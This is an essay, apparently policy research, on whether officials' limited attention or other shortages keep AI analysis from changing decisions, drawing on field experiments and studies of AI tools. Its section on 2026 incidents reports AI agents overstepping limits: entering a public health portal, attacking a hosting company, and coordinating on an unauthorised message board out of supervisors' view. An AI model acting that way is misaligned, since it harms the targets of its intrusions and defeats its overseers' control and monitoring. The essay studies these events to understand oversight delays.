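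For a government that already has several good forecasts on the release, searching a thousand decisions is probably a better use of compute than making another thousand forecasts. Extra forecasts on one question stop helping after about five or ten because they share errors, but the search might find a decision that nobody was considering. However, the systems rank decisions by what they expect to matter, so they will tend to miss the same surprises that the officials miss. A partial remedy is to reserve a fixed part of the minister's attention, say one hour in six, for items that scored low but that a system with different training ranks highly, or that an official who disagrees with the ranking thinks important. In the treaty example, this hedge did little harm when she was right and helped a good deal when she was wrong.

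False alarms limit how useful the search can be. Suppose one decision in a thousand is decisive, and the system recognises it 90 per cent of the time but also flags 5 per cent of the ordinary ones. It will flag about 51 decisions in every thousand, and usually one of them will be decisive. At six hours each, the minister would need 306 hours to consider them all. She might manage ten minutes each, but after forty false alarms she would probably discount the next warning, as the officers of December 1941 discounted theirs.

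### Choosing before the crisis

If people rarely recognise the moment until it has passed, they can decide beforehand what will count as the moment and what they will do. Since the crash of 1987, American stock exchanges have had rules that halt trading when prices fall too far, so nobody has to decide during a panic whether it is serious. A 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 generally stops trading for fifteen minutes. Simon's father did the same with his rule against signing anything in front of a salesman.

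The minister and the ally could agree that if independent testers find a model can break into hospital systems without help, neither country will allow its release until hospitals have had sixty days to repair the weakness. Parliament could approve emergency money for hospitals in advance, to be released if the security agency confirms an attack in an allied country. Analysis helps most with such agreements before the event, while the people they will bind still have time to read it. The staff could use as much compute as they liked to simulate how often a proposed trigger would have gone off by mistake and what it would have missed.

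How sure officials need to be depends on the action that a trigger sets off. Blocking the release permanently costs $40 million, so it requires a 4 per cent chance of an attack. Suppose that a month's delay costs only $4 million and gives the agency time to establish whether an attack is coming. If the probability of an attack is p, and p is below 4 per cent, the answer is worth 960p million dollars. The delay is then worthwhile if p is above about 0.4 per cent, a tenth of the level that justifies a block. Officials therefore don't need to be sure that an attack is coming before they take a cheap, reversible action. Wohlstetter similarly concluded from Pearl Harbor that no source of information would provide certainty and that "our plans must work without it".

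Triggers also have weaknesses. A low threshold produces more false alarms, and the delays add up if every company's model sets one off. Companies that know the test can train a model to pass it without making the model safer. A trigger also covers only dangers that somebody imagined, and Schelling listed genuine novelty introduced by the enemy among the causes of surprise. Negotiating a trigger may still prepare people for dangers it doesn't cover. In a comment on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, a scenario planner said that the main value of such exercises often comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future.

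The agreement also has to hold once the trigger is met. The company's managers will tell the minister that the testers made a mistake, or that the rule wasn't written for this kind of model. Sometimes they will be right, so she needs a way to depart from the agreement. But if she can do so alone in an afternoon, she will again be deciding under pressure in the few hours she has. The agreement could instead let her lift the delay only with the ally's consent, or after a second group of testers has repeated the work.

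## Is it lack of attention that keeps analysis from being used?

The minister could read everything her staff send about the release and still allow it because the company employs thousands of people in her constituency. She could want to block it but have no inspectors to enforce the order. Or she could dismiss the analysis because she suspects that the AI system that produced it favours its maker. More time to read would not change the outcome in any of these cases. The attention claim holds only if she lacks time and care but has enough will, trust and power to act on what she reads.

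Each shortage has its own remedy, so one can try to tell them apart by seeing which remedy works.

| What the official lacks | What should change the decision | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | A short message at a moment when she has time for it | A better report that she must find time to read |
| Trust | The same message from a source she believes | More time with a source she doubts |
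| Will | A change in what she stands to gain or lose | Any message, however short |
| Power to act | Staff, money or a routine for carrying out the decision | Further persuasion |

Officials choose what to read, and one who has already decided not to act has as little reason to pay attention as Downs's voter, so she may leave a report unopened just as a busy official does. Researchers can't separate these two cases by counting readers. They can come closer with experiments that put findings in front of officials and then follow what they do.

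### Forty-five minutes with a mayor

In October and November 2016, Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities held a convention for mayors who were about to begin four-year terms. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, used it to test whether research changes what governments do. From the 1,818 mayors who were coming, they picked 881 at random and invited them by email and text message to a session on raising local tax revenue. An instructor spent half an hour explaining what trials had found about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. In Peru, for example, simple letters had raised compliance by 10 per cent. Fifteen minutes of questions followed, and each mayor left with a printed brief.

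The session drew 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities and reached 81 per cent of them. In the group without invitations, 31.7 per cent of those who answered said that their municipality sent reminders. Attending the session raised that figure by an estimated 10.3 percentage points. Because mayors chose whether to attend, the researchers compared all the invited mayors with all the others and attributed the difference to those who came. The standard error is 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points. The average effect across all invited mayors was about four points.

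This is roughly what someone who blames attention would predict. The trials were already in print, the oldest for twenty years, so nobody needed to produce more analysis. The mayors had lacked a 45-minute session presenting the results. The researchers also emailed a link to the brief to invited mayors who had missed the session, and few of them clicked on it. The brief contained the same findings, but the mayors had to find time to read it themselves. That comparison is not strong evidence, because mayors who skip a session on taxes may also care less about taxes.

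In the experiment, mayors who could not stand again were about as likely to attend and to adopt the letters as those facing re-election. This suggests that mayors did not need the prospect of votes to act on what they heard, though the sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference. Municipal tax officials, who had not been invited themselves, also held more accurate beliefs about the letters more than a year later, so some mayors must have passed on what they had learned.

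Three features of the experiment limit how far its findings apply to the minister. First, the researchers chose the letters partly because they are cheap, simple and not politically sensitive, so a mayor who believed in them was almost certain to have the will and the power to send them. Blocking a company's product is none of these things. Second, the mayors heard the findings from an organisation they trusted, together with well-known universities. Third, the researchers could not rule out that mayors had only learned that reminder letters existed, or that a plain recommendation would have worked as well as the evidence did. If a plain recommendation is enough, the mayors were acting on trust, and the quality of the research mattered only to whoever decided what to recommend.

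The session also took up attention that most of the mayors would otherwise have spent meeting other mayors or learning about budgets. The researchers did not measure what the mayors lost by missing those activities.

In a companion experiment on how officials respond to the quality of evidence, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, estimated how an early-childhood programme would affect test scores in their own municipality. They could then give up lottery tickets for a trip to the United States to see the result of a real trial. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw a result moved their estimates towards it, though about a quarter of the officials did not change theirs at all. The researchers found no sign that officials on average gave more weight to results that confirmed what they already thought.

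They were much less good at telling strong evidence from weak. Suppose an official puts a weight π on a trial and 1 − π on what she believed before. Under standard assumptions, an ideal reader's ratio

π / (1 − π)

rises in proportion to the number of people in the trial. One trial, from Colombia, was 10.9 times as large as another, from Jamaica, but the officials' ratio was only 1.8 times as high. For two American trials the sizes differed by a factor of 37.9 and the ratios by 5.4. Hjort and colleagues could not say whether officials trusted the large trials too little or the small ones too much. Either way, it is bad news for anyone who hopes to improve decisions by making analysis more precise. The model with two limits assumed that the minister knows how precise her analysis is. If she notices only a fraction of the difference, as these officials did, better analysis changes her mind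 less than the model predicts even when she reads all of it.

### Cities that remembered the result and dropped it

Many of the mayors in Brasília acted on what they learned, but most of the American cities that took part in a different set of trials did not, although they had far more reason to.

Between 2015 and 2019, thirty cities ran 73 trials with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a group that applies psychology to government. Most of the trials tested a letter or email, such as one asking people to pay an overdue fine. In 21 trials the city reworded a message it was already sending, and in the other 52 the message was new. For *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) later asked every city department involved whether it had kept using the tested version. The cities had helped to design the messages and had cleared the legal and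 political obstacles before the trials began. The messages cost little and, on average, raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from about 15 per cent. At the end the city's leaders got a presentation and a report a few pages long. If a short message at a good moment is enough to get analysis used, these cities should have adopted nearly everything that worked.

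Cities adopted the tested version in 27 per cent of cases. Their staff had not forgotten the results. Several of those the researchers contacted, some of them years later, said they remembered what the trial had found, and in 14 of 15 cases they were right. The strength of the result also made little difference, as cities adopted 30 per cent of the letters that had a clear positive effect and 25 per cent of those that had appeared to do harm.

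By far the best predictor was whether the city had been sending a letter of that kind before the trial. Cities adopted the new wording 67 per cent of the time when they already sent the letter, such as a yearly notice about business taxes, but kept using a letter created for the trial only 12 per cent of the time. Academics and staff of such units had expected a gap of 11 percentage points, not 55. Printing and postage can't account for the gap, because it is as large for emails and other online messages. How well a city is run doesn't seem to explain it either, because the gap was the same when the researchers compared departments within one city. Cities that didn't keep a new letter went back to sending nothing. DellaVigna and colleagues call this organisational inertia. Someone already has the job of sending a yearly letter and can easily change its wording, whereas somebody has to take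 on a new one.

Evidence did affect adoption when a letter was already part of a city's routine. Among these existing letters, cities adopted 90 per cent of the clear successes and 45 per cent of the rest, though these percentages come from only 21 trials. Because of inertia, the average outcome improved by only 0.89 points. It would have improved by 2.70 points if every city had adopted the best version it tested whenever that version helped. Cities got about 71 per cent of the possible gain for existing letters and about 13 per cent for new ones.

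The researchers then asked city employees what would have helped them to adopt successful letters. One group had worked on 25 of the successful trials whose letters were not adopted, and another 45 officials had not taken part in the trials. Both groups ranked priority from decision-makers first, help with logistics, staff and training lower, and stronger evidence and simple reminders last. One respondent explained that if a manager does not expect an employee to do this work, "it falls off their priority list". The ranking agrees with what the cities did, but it is weak evidence because people asked what their office needs may well prefer staff and backing to a free reminder.

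The cities had absorbed their results but fell short at the later stage, where somebody has to take on a new task and keep doing it. A defender of the attention claim can fairly answer that priority is a kind of attention, since a mayor who makes a letter a priority has to spend time giving the order, assigning somebody and checking later that it happened. Karl Deutsch counted carrying out a response as part of attention. But including this work changes the claim, which is about what officials can absorb.

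AI may be more useful at that later stage than one would expect. If the obstacle is that no employee has the job of sending a letter every March, software could draft, address and send it, and a manager would have to authorise it only once. Using computing power this way would not improve the analysis, but it might have recovered some of the 87 per cent of gains that cities lost on new letters, though nobody has tested this.

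Routine may also explain part of the Brazilian result. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the data and estimated that, among municipalities already sending letters, the session persuaded about 42 per cent to use the recommended wording, roughly ten times the rate among the others. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 21 percentage points, and another model fits the data about as well.

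The minister's order to block a release is more like a new letter than an old one. If her ministry already licenses AI models, she can attach conditions to a licence and an official will enforce them as part of the job. Without a licensing system, she has to set up enforcement in the same week as she gives the order. The triggers that she and the ally might agree in advance would also help, because she could follow an existing procedure instead of making a new decision.

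### Legislators who did not look

A third set of experiments offered elected officials information they have good reason to want, about what their voters think. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 state legislators to use a website with polling on current issues. In the first of two studies, 11 per cent of them looked at it, and in the second, 2.3 per cent did. Those who looked were no better afterwards at judging what their constituents wanted.

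The low numbers fit a shortage of attention. Invitations in the first study came in three rounds of emails and one of phone calls, and the website needed a password. The second result fits less well, because legislators who gave the data some attention should have learned something from it. Their guesses about support for eight policies, from the minimum wage to abortion, missed by about 18 points on average, the same as the guesses of legislators who saw none of the data. Kalla and Porter suggest that elected officials may resist factual information. They may be right, but logging in once doesn't mean a legislator absorbed the data. Only 22 per cent of the legislators who had logged in, fewer than sixty people, answered the later survey. With so few, the researchers could reliably have detected only an improvement of about 40 per cent or more.

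Legislators in New Mexico behaved differently in 2008. Before a special session that summer on the governor's spending proposals, researchers asked 10,690 residents about the proposals and gave a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted.

The New Mexico results concerned a question that the legislators were about to vote on and on which most of them had probably not taken a public position. The later website covered national disputes about which legislators have usually made up their minds, and no vote was waiting. Attention could explain the difference, since reading a single figure on the eve of a vote takes less of it than using a website. The value of information could also explain it, since that value is highest for someone who is still undecided. On the second explanation,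 the legislators who ignored the website did so because they judged, perhaps correctly, that nothing on it would change what they did, and not because they were short of time.

Lack of trust seems to explain little here. The website's makers stressed that its data came from a large, publicly funded survey, and no legislator or aide wrote back to question that, though people who doubt a source may just delete the email.

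### Leaders who had the warning

Scholars of government intelligence have debated the same problem for decades, though the stakes are higher in their field and they have no control groups. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that in the best-known intelligence failures, the leaders who received the analysis made the crucial mistakes most often, the analysts occasionally, and the people who collected the information seldom.

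If Betts is right, a government that buys better analysis is usually improving the wrong part of the process. He thought leaders make mistakes because their assumptions about policy narrow what they can see, and because their administrative workload leaves them little time to reflect. More time would help only with the second problem. On balance, he thought such failures were political and psychological more often than organisational, so his view probably counts against the claim that attention is the limit, or at least against a version that blames nothing else.

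Famous failures are also a biased sample. Historians write about cases in which a warning later turned up in the files, which makes the leader who ignored it look worse. When analysts had no warning to give, there is no such document to find. Betts's ranking may therefore understate how often the analysis was missing.

### Reports that nobody opens

People who think readers' attention is the limit often point to counts of unread reports. The largest, *Which World Bank Reports Are Widely Read?* (Doemeland and Trevino, 2014), covered 1,611 of the World Bank's policy reports from the financial years 2008 to 2012. More than 31 per cent of them, about 500 reports, had never been downloaded. About 13 per cent had at least 250 downloads, and almost 87 per cent had never been cited. Of all the reports, about 55 per cent were meant to inform a government's policy and 49 per cent to inform public debate,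 and a report could have both purposes.

The World Bank objected to the conclusion that newspapers drew. Its *Of report downloads and impact* points out that the count covered a single database, and that the governments that had commissioned the reports received them directly, by email or on paper. It also cites a survey in which most government counterparts thought the reports had achieved their aims. According to the survey, more than three quarters of the reports had led to changes in policy, regulation or institutions. Officials who asked for a report have some reason to say it was useful, but the objection is still a good one. If an education ministry asks how to keep girls in school and three people in the ministry read the answer, the report has had all the attention it needed, even if nobody downloaded it.

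Reports that cost more to produce had more readers, as did those with help from the Bank's research department. The extra effort may have attracted readers, which would count against the attention claim, or the Bank may spend more on subjects that more people already want to read about, such as large middle-income countries.

United Nations figures have the same weakness. The Star's *UN report finds United Nations reports are not widely read* (2025) covers Secretary-General António Guterres's account of a review of the UN's work. The secretariat produced 1,100 reports in 2024, 20 per cent more than in 1990, and the UN system supported 27,000 meetings of 240 bodies. The top 5 per cent of the reports were each downloaded more than 5,500 times, while one in five had fewer than 1,000 downloads. Guterres added that "downloading doesn't necessarily mean reading".

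But many UN reports exist because a body such as the General Assembly asked for them. A government can ask for a report to show concern, postpone a decision or keep a subject on the agenda, without ever meaning to act on its contents. Such a report goes unread because nobody needs to read it, and giving delegates more time would not change that.

These counts show that institutions were already producing more than the public would read when people did the writing, and cheaper writing will presumably widen the gap. But they don't measure how many decisions would have been different if somebody had read the rest. Measuring that would require giving a random sample of unread reports to the officials they concerned and seeing how many changed anything. The Brazilian experiment tested only one subject, and it was a promising one rather than one picked at random.

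### Where attention fits among the coming bottlenecks

Forethought wrote in 2026 that AI tools for working out what is true were increasingly held back because nobody had put in the work to build what AI models could already support. Two years earlier, the main obstacle had been the quality of the models. As AI takes over research and development, Forethought expects three other things to become scarce: compute, adoption and trust, and ways to check whether a tool's answers are right.

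Readers' attention is not on the list, but a lack of it helps explain part of the list. Forethought notes that a very good tool does nothing if the right people don't use it. Starting to use one takes time, because somebody has to try it, compare it with what the office does now and show colleagues how it works. A busy ministry has to find that time once, whereas it has to find time for reading every week. The American cities wouldn't take on one new letter, which suggests that time to start can be harder to find than time to read.

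Checking AI analysis tools also takes human attention. Where no outcome is available to score a tool against, the basic method is for people to supply examples and judgements, or for developers to use their own judgement in building it. Forethought expects this to become disproportionately expensive as the rest of the work is automated. The scarce time here is that of experts and developers, who have to judge what good analysis is before any minister sees it. Forecasting mostly avoids this problem because forecasts can be scored against outcomes. Forethought also expects a visible track record to help forecasting tools win users.

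The compute that comes first on Forethought's list is for building tools, including running large numbers of AI researchers and their experiments. The attention claim is about the compute for running those tools to produce analysis, so the two are compatible. A government could be short of the first kind and still have enough of the second to produce far more analysis than its ministers can use. Trust competes most directly with attention as an explanation for unused analysis, and trust lock-in comes from granting trust too soon.

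### Two incidents in 2026

Events in 2026 allow a rough test. In two of them, an AI system did something that officials clearly needed to know about, and one can ask what was missing each time there was a delay.

The first case is that of an OpenAI agent that entered the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. OpenAI found out in August, the government heard in September, and a hearing followed in October. Between June and August, either no monitoring system had flagged the entry or nobody had looked at what was flagged, and we can't tell which from the dates alone. More computing power might have helped in either case, since AI systems can read logs that people have no time for. Between August and September the company knew but the government did not, so the problem was a lack of disclosure, and more free time for ministers would not have helped. The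 government's own attention could have been the limit only from September onwards, and most governments take longer than a month to hold a hearing.

OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and OpenAI says it established on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The attack was traced much faster than the one in Australia, perhaps because the victim had noticed it. In August METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. One person spending a minute on each item would need almost 1,200 hours to read them all. Human attention was too limited here, but the shortage was among the people supervising the agents, and software could have done much of the reading.

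The official response took longer. A United States senator opened an inquiry in September, some seven weeks after OpenAI identified its agents. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Lack of attention is a poor explanation for the choice of a voluntary accord. The attack had been public for over two months, and Axios reported that Trump had said earlier in September that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. Whether or not he was right, he had not overlooked the question. Attention could still have mattered for members of Congress with no settled view, but these dates are not evidence about them.

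Having too much to read did not account for most of the delay before officials acted in either case. But two incidents are few, and both were single striking events that any official would read about. The attention claim is about what happens when ten such events occur at once, or when the important one looks dull.

### An experiment that would decide

Earlier experiments don't separate the explanations because each changed several things at once. The session in Brasília, for example, gave mayors time, a trusted source, a condensed message and an easy policy. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to study a real decision that has a political downside for an official and vary one thing at a time.

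One group of officials would get a standard brief. A second would get the same brief, with an hour set aside to read it and ask questions. A third would get a much better analysis, made with far more computing power, in a brief of the same length and with no extra time. A fourth would get the standard brief and a member of staff to carry out whatever they decided. Researchers would use a short quiz to test what each official had understood, and a year later they would check what each had done.

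If attention is the limit, the extra hour should change decisions and the better analysis should not. If analysis is still the limit, the better analysis should change decisions and the extra hour should not. If the staff member makes the most difference, the obstacle is a lack of power to act, as it seems to have been in the American cities. If officials who do well on the quiz still decide as the others do, whatever they received, they lack either will or trust. A fifth group that gets the same brief from a different source would help to tell which. The attention claim would be weakened most if the staff member had a large effect and the extra hour had none.

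Such an experiment would have to be large. Detecting a rise from 32 to 42 per cent, about the size of the Brazilian effect, takes around 360 officials in each group by the usual statistical standards if everybody takes part. If only 38 per cent attend, as in Brasília, it takes about 2,500. Four groups would then need about 10,000 mayors, but Brazil has only 5,570. Recruiting only officials who promise beforehand to attend would cut the total to about 1,450, but those officials are the most willing to learn, so the experiment would make officials in general look more willing than they are.

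## Does more AI analysis help busy people or overload them?

Under the attention claim, extra analysis soon adds little, so a ministry that buys too much loses only the price of the computing. But a minister who feels obliged to look at everything she receives might make worse decisions than if she had received less, and then the extra analysis would do harm even if it were free. This cannot happen in the model with two limits, which assumes that she can freely ignore whatever she has no time for.

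Stock analysts are good subjects for studying whether more analysis helps busy people or overloads them. They read a great deal and forecast companies' profits to a deadline, and researchers can later use the companies' accounts to measure how far off each forecast was.

### Richer reports and worse forecasts

In December 2023 the financial data company FactSet added an AI tool called Mercury to the platform it sells to banks and brokers. Analysts could question FactSet's databases in ordinary language and have the tool turn the answers into charts and slides. Existing subscribers paid nothing extra. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026) used the launch to study what happens when analysts suddenly get much more information for the same effort.

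Xue and colleagues collected 162,862 reports on American companies from January 2022 to October 2024. They kept those that came with a new profit forecast and whose writers had published both before and after the launch. This left 46,853 report-company pairs from 413 teams at 21 brokers. A language model counted the distinct sources, topics and methods in each report. The researchers then compared how reports citing FactSet changed after the launch with how other reports changed, allowing for lasting differences between analysts and for yearly changes at each company and broker.

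Reports citing FactSet came to draw on 26 per cent more sources, cover 24 per cent more topics and use 21 per cent more analytical methods, relative to other reports. They also became about three percentage points more likely to appear within three days of a company's results.

The forecasts in these reports got worse, though. Xue and colleagues scored each forecast by subtracting the analyst's error from the median error of everyone who had forecast the same company in the previous 90 days, then dividing by the standard deviation of those errors. After the launch, the score of FactSet reports fell by 0.157 relative to other reports. If the median error is 10 cents a share and the standard deviation is 4 cents, an analyst who used to be wrong by 8 cents would now be wrong by about 8.6. That is a modest loss, but the tool was supposed to make analysts better informed. Investors also traded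 less around these reports, by about a fifth of the average increase in trading that a report brings.

The loss fell mainly on busy analysts. Xue and colleagues measured busyness in three ways:

| How they divided the analysts | Change in accuracy, busier | Change in accuracy, less busy |
|---|---|---|
| Many or few companies to follow | −0.174 | +0.044 |
| Small or large team | −0.191 | −0.020 |
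| Forecasts for several companies that day, or for one | −0.205 | −0.066 |

Analysts with time to spare got no measurable benefit in accuracy from much richer reports, since none of their figures differs reliably from zero, and analysts who were short of time did worse. The gap between the two groups is less certain than the figures for busy analysts. By the researchers' one-tailed tests, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance is 0.029 when busyness is measured by number of companies, 0.069 by team size and 0.092 by busy days, so only the first passes the usual 5 per cent threshold.

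### Was it the reader or the reading matter?

Xue and colleagues tested whether the tool had made the information in the reports worse. They trained a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, to predict profits from counts of the positive and negative signals in each report, the company's past results and the recent average of analysts' forecasts. Worse information should have made the predictions less accurate, but their accuracy did not change measurably after the tool's launch, even for the reports of busy analysts. The researchers concluded that the information was still good and that the analysts could not process all of it.

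This comparison is clever, but it proves less than it seems to. A machine given a company's latest profits and other analysts' forecasts could predict fairly well while making almost no use of the report, so its steady accuracy is weak evidence about the report's contents. The machine also worked from counts of signals, which would not distinguish a confident paragraph that misled an analyst from any other signal. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the machine may have benefited from training on some later data. In their more direct test, the share of positive and negative signals in a report predicted the next change in profits about as well after the launch as before. They also found no sign that the reports had become more repetitive or harder to read, or that the loss was greater in reports published quickly.

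Their account of how the overload works is weaker. They suggest that analysts received more signals that contradicted each other and struggled to reconcile them. Conflict between signals did rise in FactSet reports, by 0.016 on their scale, and each one-unit increase in conflict went with a loss of 0.256 in accuracy. Together these figures imply a loss of about 0.004, less than 3 per cent of the fall they are trying to explain. Their measure of conflict is crude, though, and may miss most of what confuses a reader.

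The larger weakness is that Xue and colleagues did not observe analysts using the tool. They could see only whether a report cited FactSet, which analysts had done for years without AI. Some of the other reports were probably written with ChatGPT. The researchers argue that both errors would make the effect look smaller than it is, which is right if the errors are random. But the share of reports citing FactSet rose from about a quarter to nearly half, and analysts may have turned to it for the companies that were hardest to forecast. The results were similar when the researchers left out analysts who switched, and reports citing rival data companies showed no such change, so the flaw is not obviously fatal.

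Accuracy here is also relative to other analysts, so if the others improved by using better tools, FactSet's users would have fallen behind without getting any worse. Mercury in 2024 mostly found and displayed information, while an AI system of 2026 that forecasts about as well as the best people could give the analyst a number to start from.

### When people must review what AI writes

At software companies, people have to approve AI's output as well as read it. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague normally checks it before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. The company reached the target ten months later.

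By then developers were submitting 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The company closed the gap mostly with AI reviewers, which went from reviewing about 19 per cent of pull requests to 84 per cent. People reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, and commented on 21 per cent, down from 39 per cent.

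The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month before and after, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have a fixed amount of attention and to approve whatever exceeds it without comment. But a working programmer has time to comment on far more than three a month, so the figure may reflect habit, or what reviewers think is worth commenting on, more than a lack of time.

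He and colleagues found no sudden harm. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Both measures miss faults that take a long time to appear. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, conditions the researchers consider close to ideal. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its spending on one AI tool rose about 20-fold per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

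The gains shrink further on the way to a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. With the full range of AI tools, developers recorded 180 per cent more changes to code, but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases. The researchers explain this by supposing that each stage combines AI's output with human effort, and that neither substitutes well for the other. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. In a simple version with equal weights, output is

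[½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3)]^(−1/3),

where X is what AI supplies and H is the human effort at the next stage, both starting at 1. Doubling X raises output by 21 per cent. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26 per cent, which is practically the most that any amount of AI could add. After that, doubling the human effort would nearly double output.

In this formula extra AI work never reduces output, and the software studies taken together show fading gains rather than losses. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, where more new apps appeared but total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not rise. Either the additional apps were poor or customers had not found them, and the researchers could not tell which from their data. Counts of unread policy reports likewise don't show whether the reports were poor or readers had not found them.

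AI has not clearly reduced the burden on code reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that developers use it to understand changes and decide which deserve attention, and that they think it improves quality and speed. But those who had adopted it found it no easier to keep up. Teams with the longest review queues may have adopted it first, which would hide a real benefit.

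Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not carry over to other fields, since software is the most advanced use of generative AI so far. Policy analysis is like software in that AI speeds up the first stage while people still do the last. But policy papers can't be tested quickly by running them, as code can, so harm could go unnoticed for longer. On the other hand, the minister's staff can throw away 999 of a thousand forecasts, whereas somebody or something has to approve every pull request. Reviewing pull requests is more like work that officials have to sign item by item, such as licence applications and replies to parliament. If AI tripled the number of these, officials would probably do what the programmers did and approve more of them without comment.

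### Experiments in which AI helped

People do better with AI in other settings. Some of this evidence comes from experiments that assigned AI help at random or from events that switched it off for everyone at once, and it deserves as much weight as the study of stock analysts.

The most recent study is a small pilot by Ming (2026), *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*. Ming recruited 78 students and other adults in Berkeley, California, to forecast live questions from the prediction market Polymarket in teams of three. Twelve teams had no AI and fourteen could consult one of four AI models, but each person entered their own forecast. Ming multiplied the Brier scores by 100, so always answering 50 per cent scores 25. People without AI averaged 14.7, and the AI models working alone averaged 5.5.

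The people with AI used it in three ways. Twenty-four mostly adopted the model's answer and scored 10.4, better than people without AI but much worse than the models. Nine argued with it about what might make the forecast wrong and scored 3.8, close to the market's 3.5. Another nine used it to check a guess they had already made and scored 31.7, worse than if they had answered 50 per cent every time. According to Ming, they used the AI to reinforce their own reasoning instead of challenging it.

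The average error for all 42 people with AI was about 13.5, hardly better than without it. Someone who saw only this average would conclude that AI barely matters. But Ming sorted people into the three groups afterwards, by how they had worked, and the groups of nine are tiny. Team-mates also talked to each other, so their results are not independent. The people who argued with the AI scored much higher on tests of curiosity and intellectual humility, and those traits may matter more than how they used the AI. Ming presents the pilot as grounds for a larger trial.

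A 2025 study by Bertomeu and colleagues seems to contradict Xue and colleagues' findings. It examined Italian stock analysts during the month when Italy banned ChatGPT, and its results suggest that access to ChatGPT had made forecasts more accurate. Xue and colleagues reply that ChatGPT mainly took over routine work such as summarising, whereas Mercury gave analysts more to consider. This is Simon's distinction between a system that absorbs information and one that adds to it. This interpretation would explain both results, but nobody has tested it by giving the same analysts each kind of tool.

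The largest of the experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people recruited online to answer six forecasting questions with the help of an AI assistant. They instructed one assistant to follow the habits of superforecasters, and a second to be overconfident and neglect how often such events usually happen. A control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Both stronger assistants made people between 24 and 28 per cent more accurate than the control group. When one question that produced extreme answers was excluded, the superforecasting assistant improved accuracy by 41 per cent and the overconfident one by 29 per cent.

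Even a deliberately flawed assistant helped people in the experiment, which is consistent with the calculation that a busy person should follow a fairly biased adviser. The participants were not professionals, so they may have had a lot to gain from any sensible estimate. However, the researchers found no consistent evidence that weaker forecasters benefited more.

They also tested whether the group's combined forecasts were less accurate because everyone relied on the same assistant, and again found no consistent effect. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites research in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but made the group's combined judgement worse.

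Results for other professional work are mixed. Schoenegger and colleagues list experiments with management consultants, customer-support staff and law students in which AI helped the weakest performers most, and a study in medicine in which it did not improve diagnoses. There is less evidence from inside governments. They cite a study by Stray and four co-authors that found no significant change in the productivity of public-sector programmers. A trial of AI assistants for officials who write briefs would need to measure more than the time saved, because officials who draft briefs faster may send ministers more of them.

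### What separates help from overload

The studies differ in several respects at once, which makes it hard to say which one matters.

| Study | What AI supplied | Load on each person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | More sources, charts and topics | About 22 companies to follow, on average | Less accurate when busy, no clear change otherwise |
| He and colleagues | More code to approve | Twice as many reviews | Thinner review, no sudden drop in quality |
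| Ming | Forecasts and discussion | Ten questions per team | From much better to much worse, depending on use |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | Forecasts and discussion, if wanted | Six questions | More accurate |

Differences in workload would explain these results well. The clearest gains came from people who had six questions and an assistant they were free to ignore, and the clearest loss came from analysts who covered many companies or had several forecasts due on one day. But the kind of help the AI gave would explain the results just as well. In the experiments, people could adopt the AI's answer in seconds, while Mercury gave analysts more evidence to weigh before they reached their own. A ministry could cheaply test which explanation is right. If it is the second, busy officials would benefit from AI that gives them a forecast and be hurt by AI that gives them more material to read,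 even when both systems are equally good.

Conflict between sources may matter more than Xue and colleagues' figures suggest, because people are bad at weighing evidence of uneven quality, as the officials in the Brazilian experiment were. Giving such an official two more weak sources that conflict with a strong one could easily leave them further from the truth.

Xue and colleagues recommend that AI tools rank their findings and reconcile the ones that disagree, instead of returning more of them. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, make a similar proposal for companies choosing among new product ideas. They argue that people faced with many ideas rely on rules of thumb that disadvantage unfamiliar ones, and rate ideas higher when AI has worded them fluently. They would have AI rate the ideas alongside past experts' ratings and pass on only those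 that need careful review. In some cases they would also hide the AI's reasons, since people check a recommendation less when it comes with an explanation. If they are right, a long list of AI-written policy options would mainly help the options the ministry already favoured. Their paper is a framework built on earlier research, and neither team tested whether ranking removes the harm.

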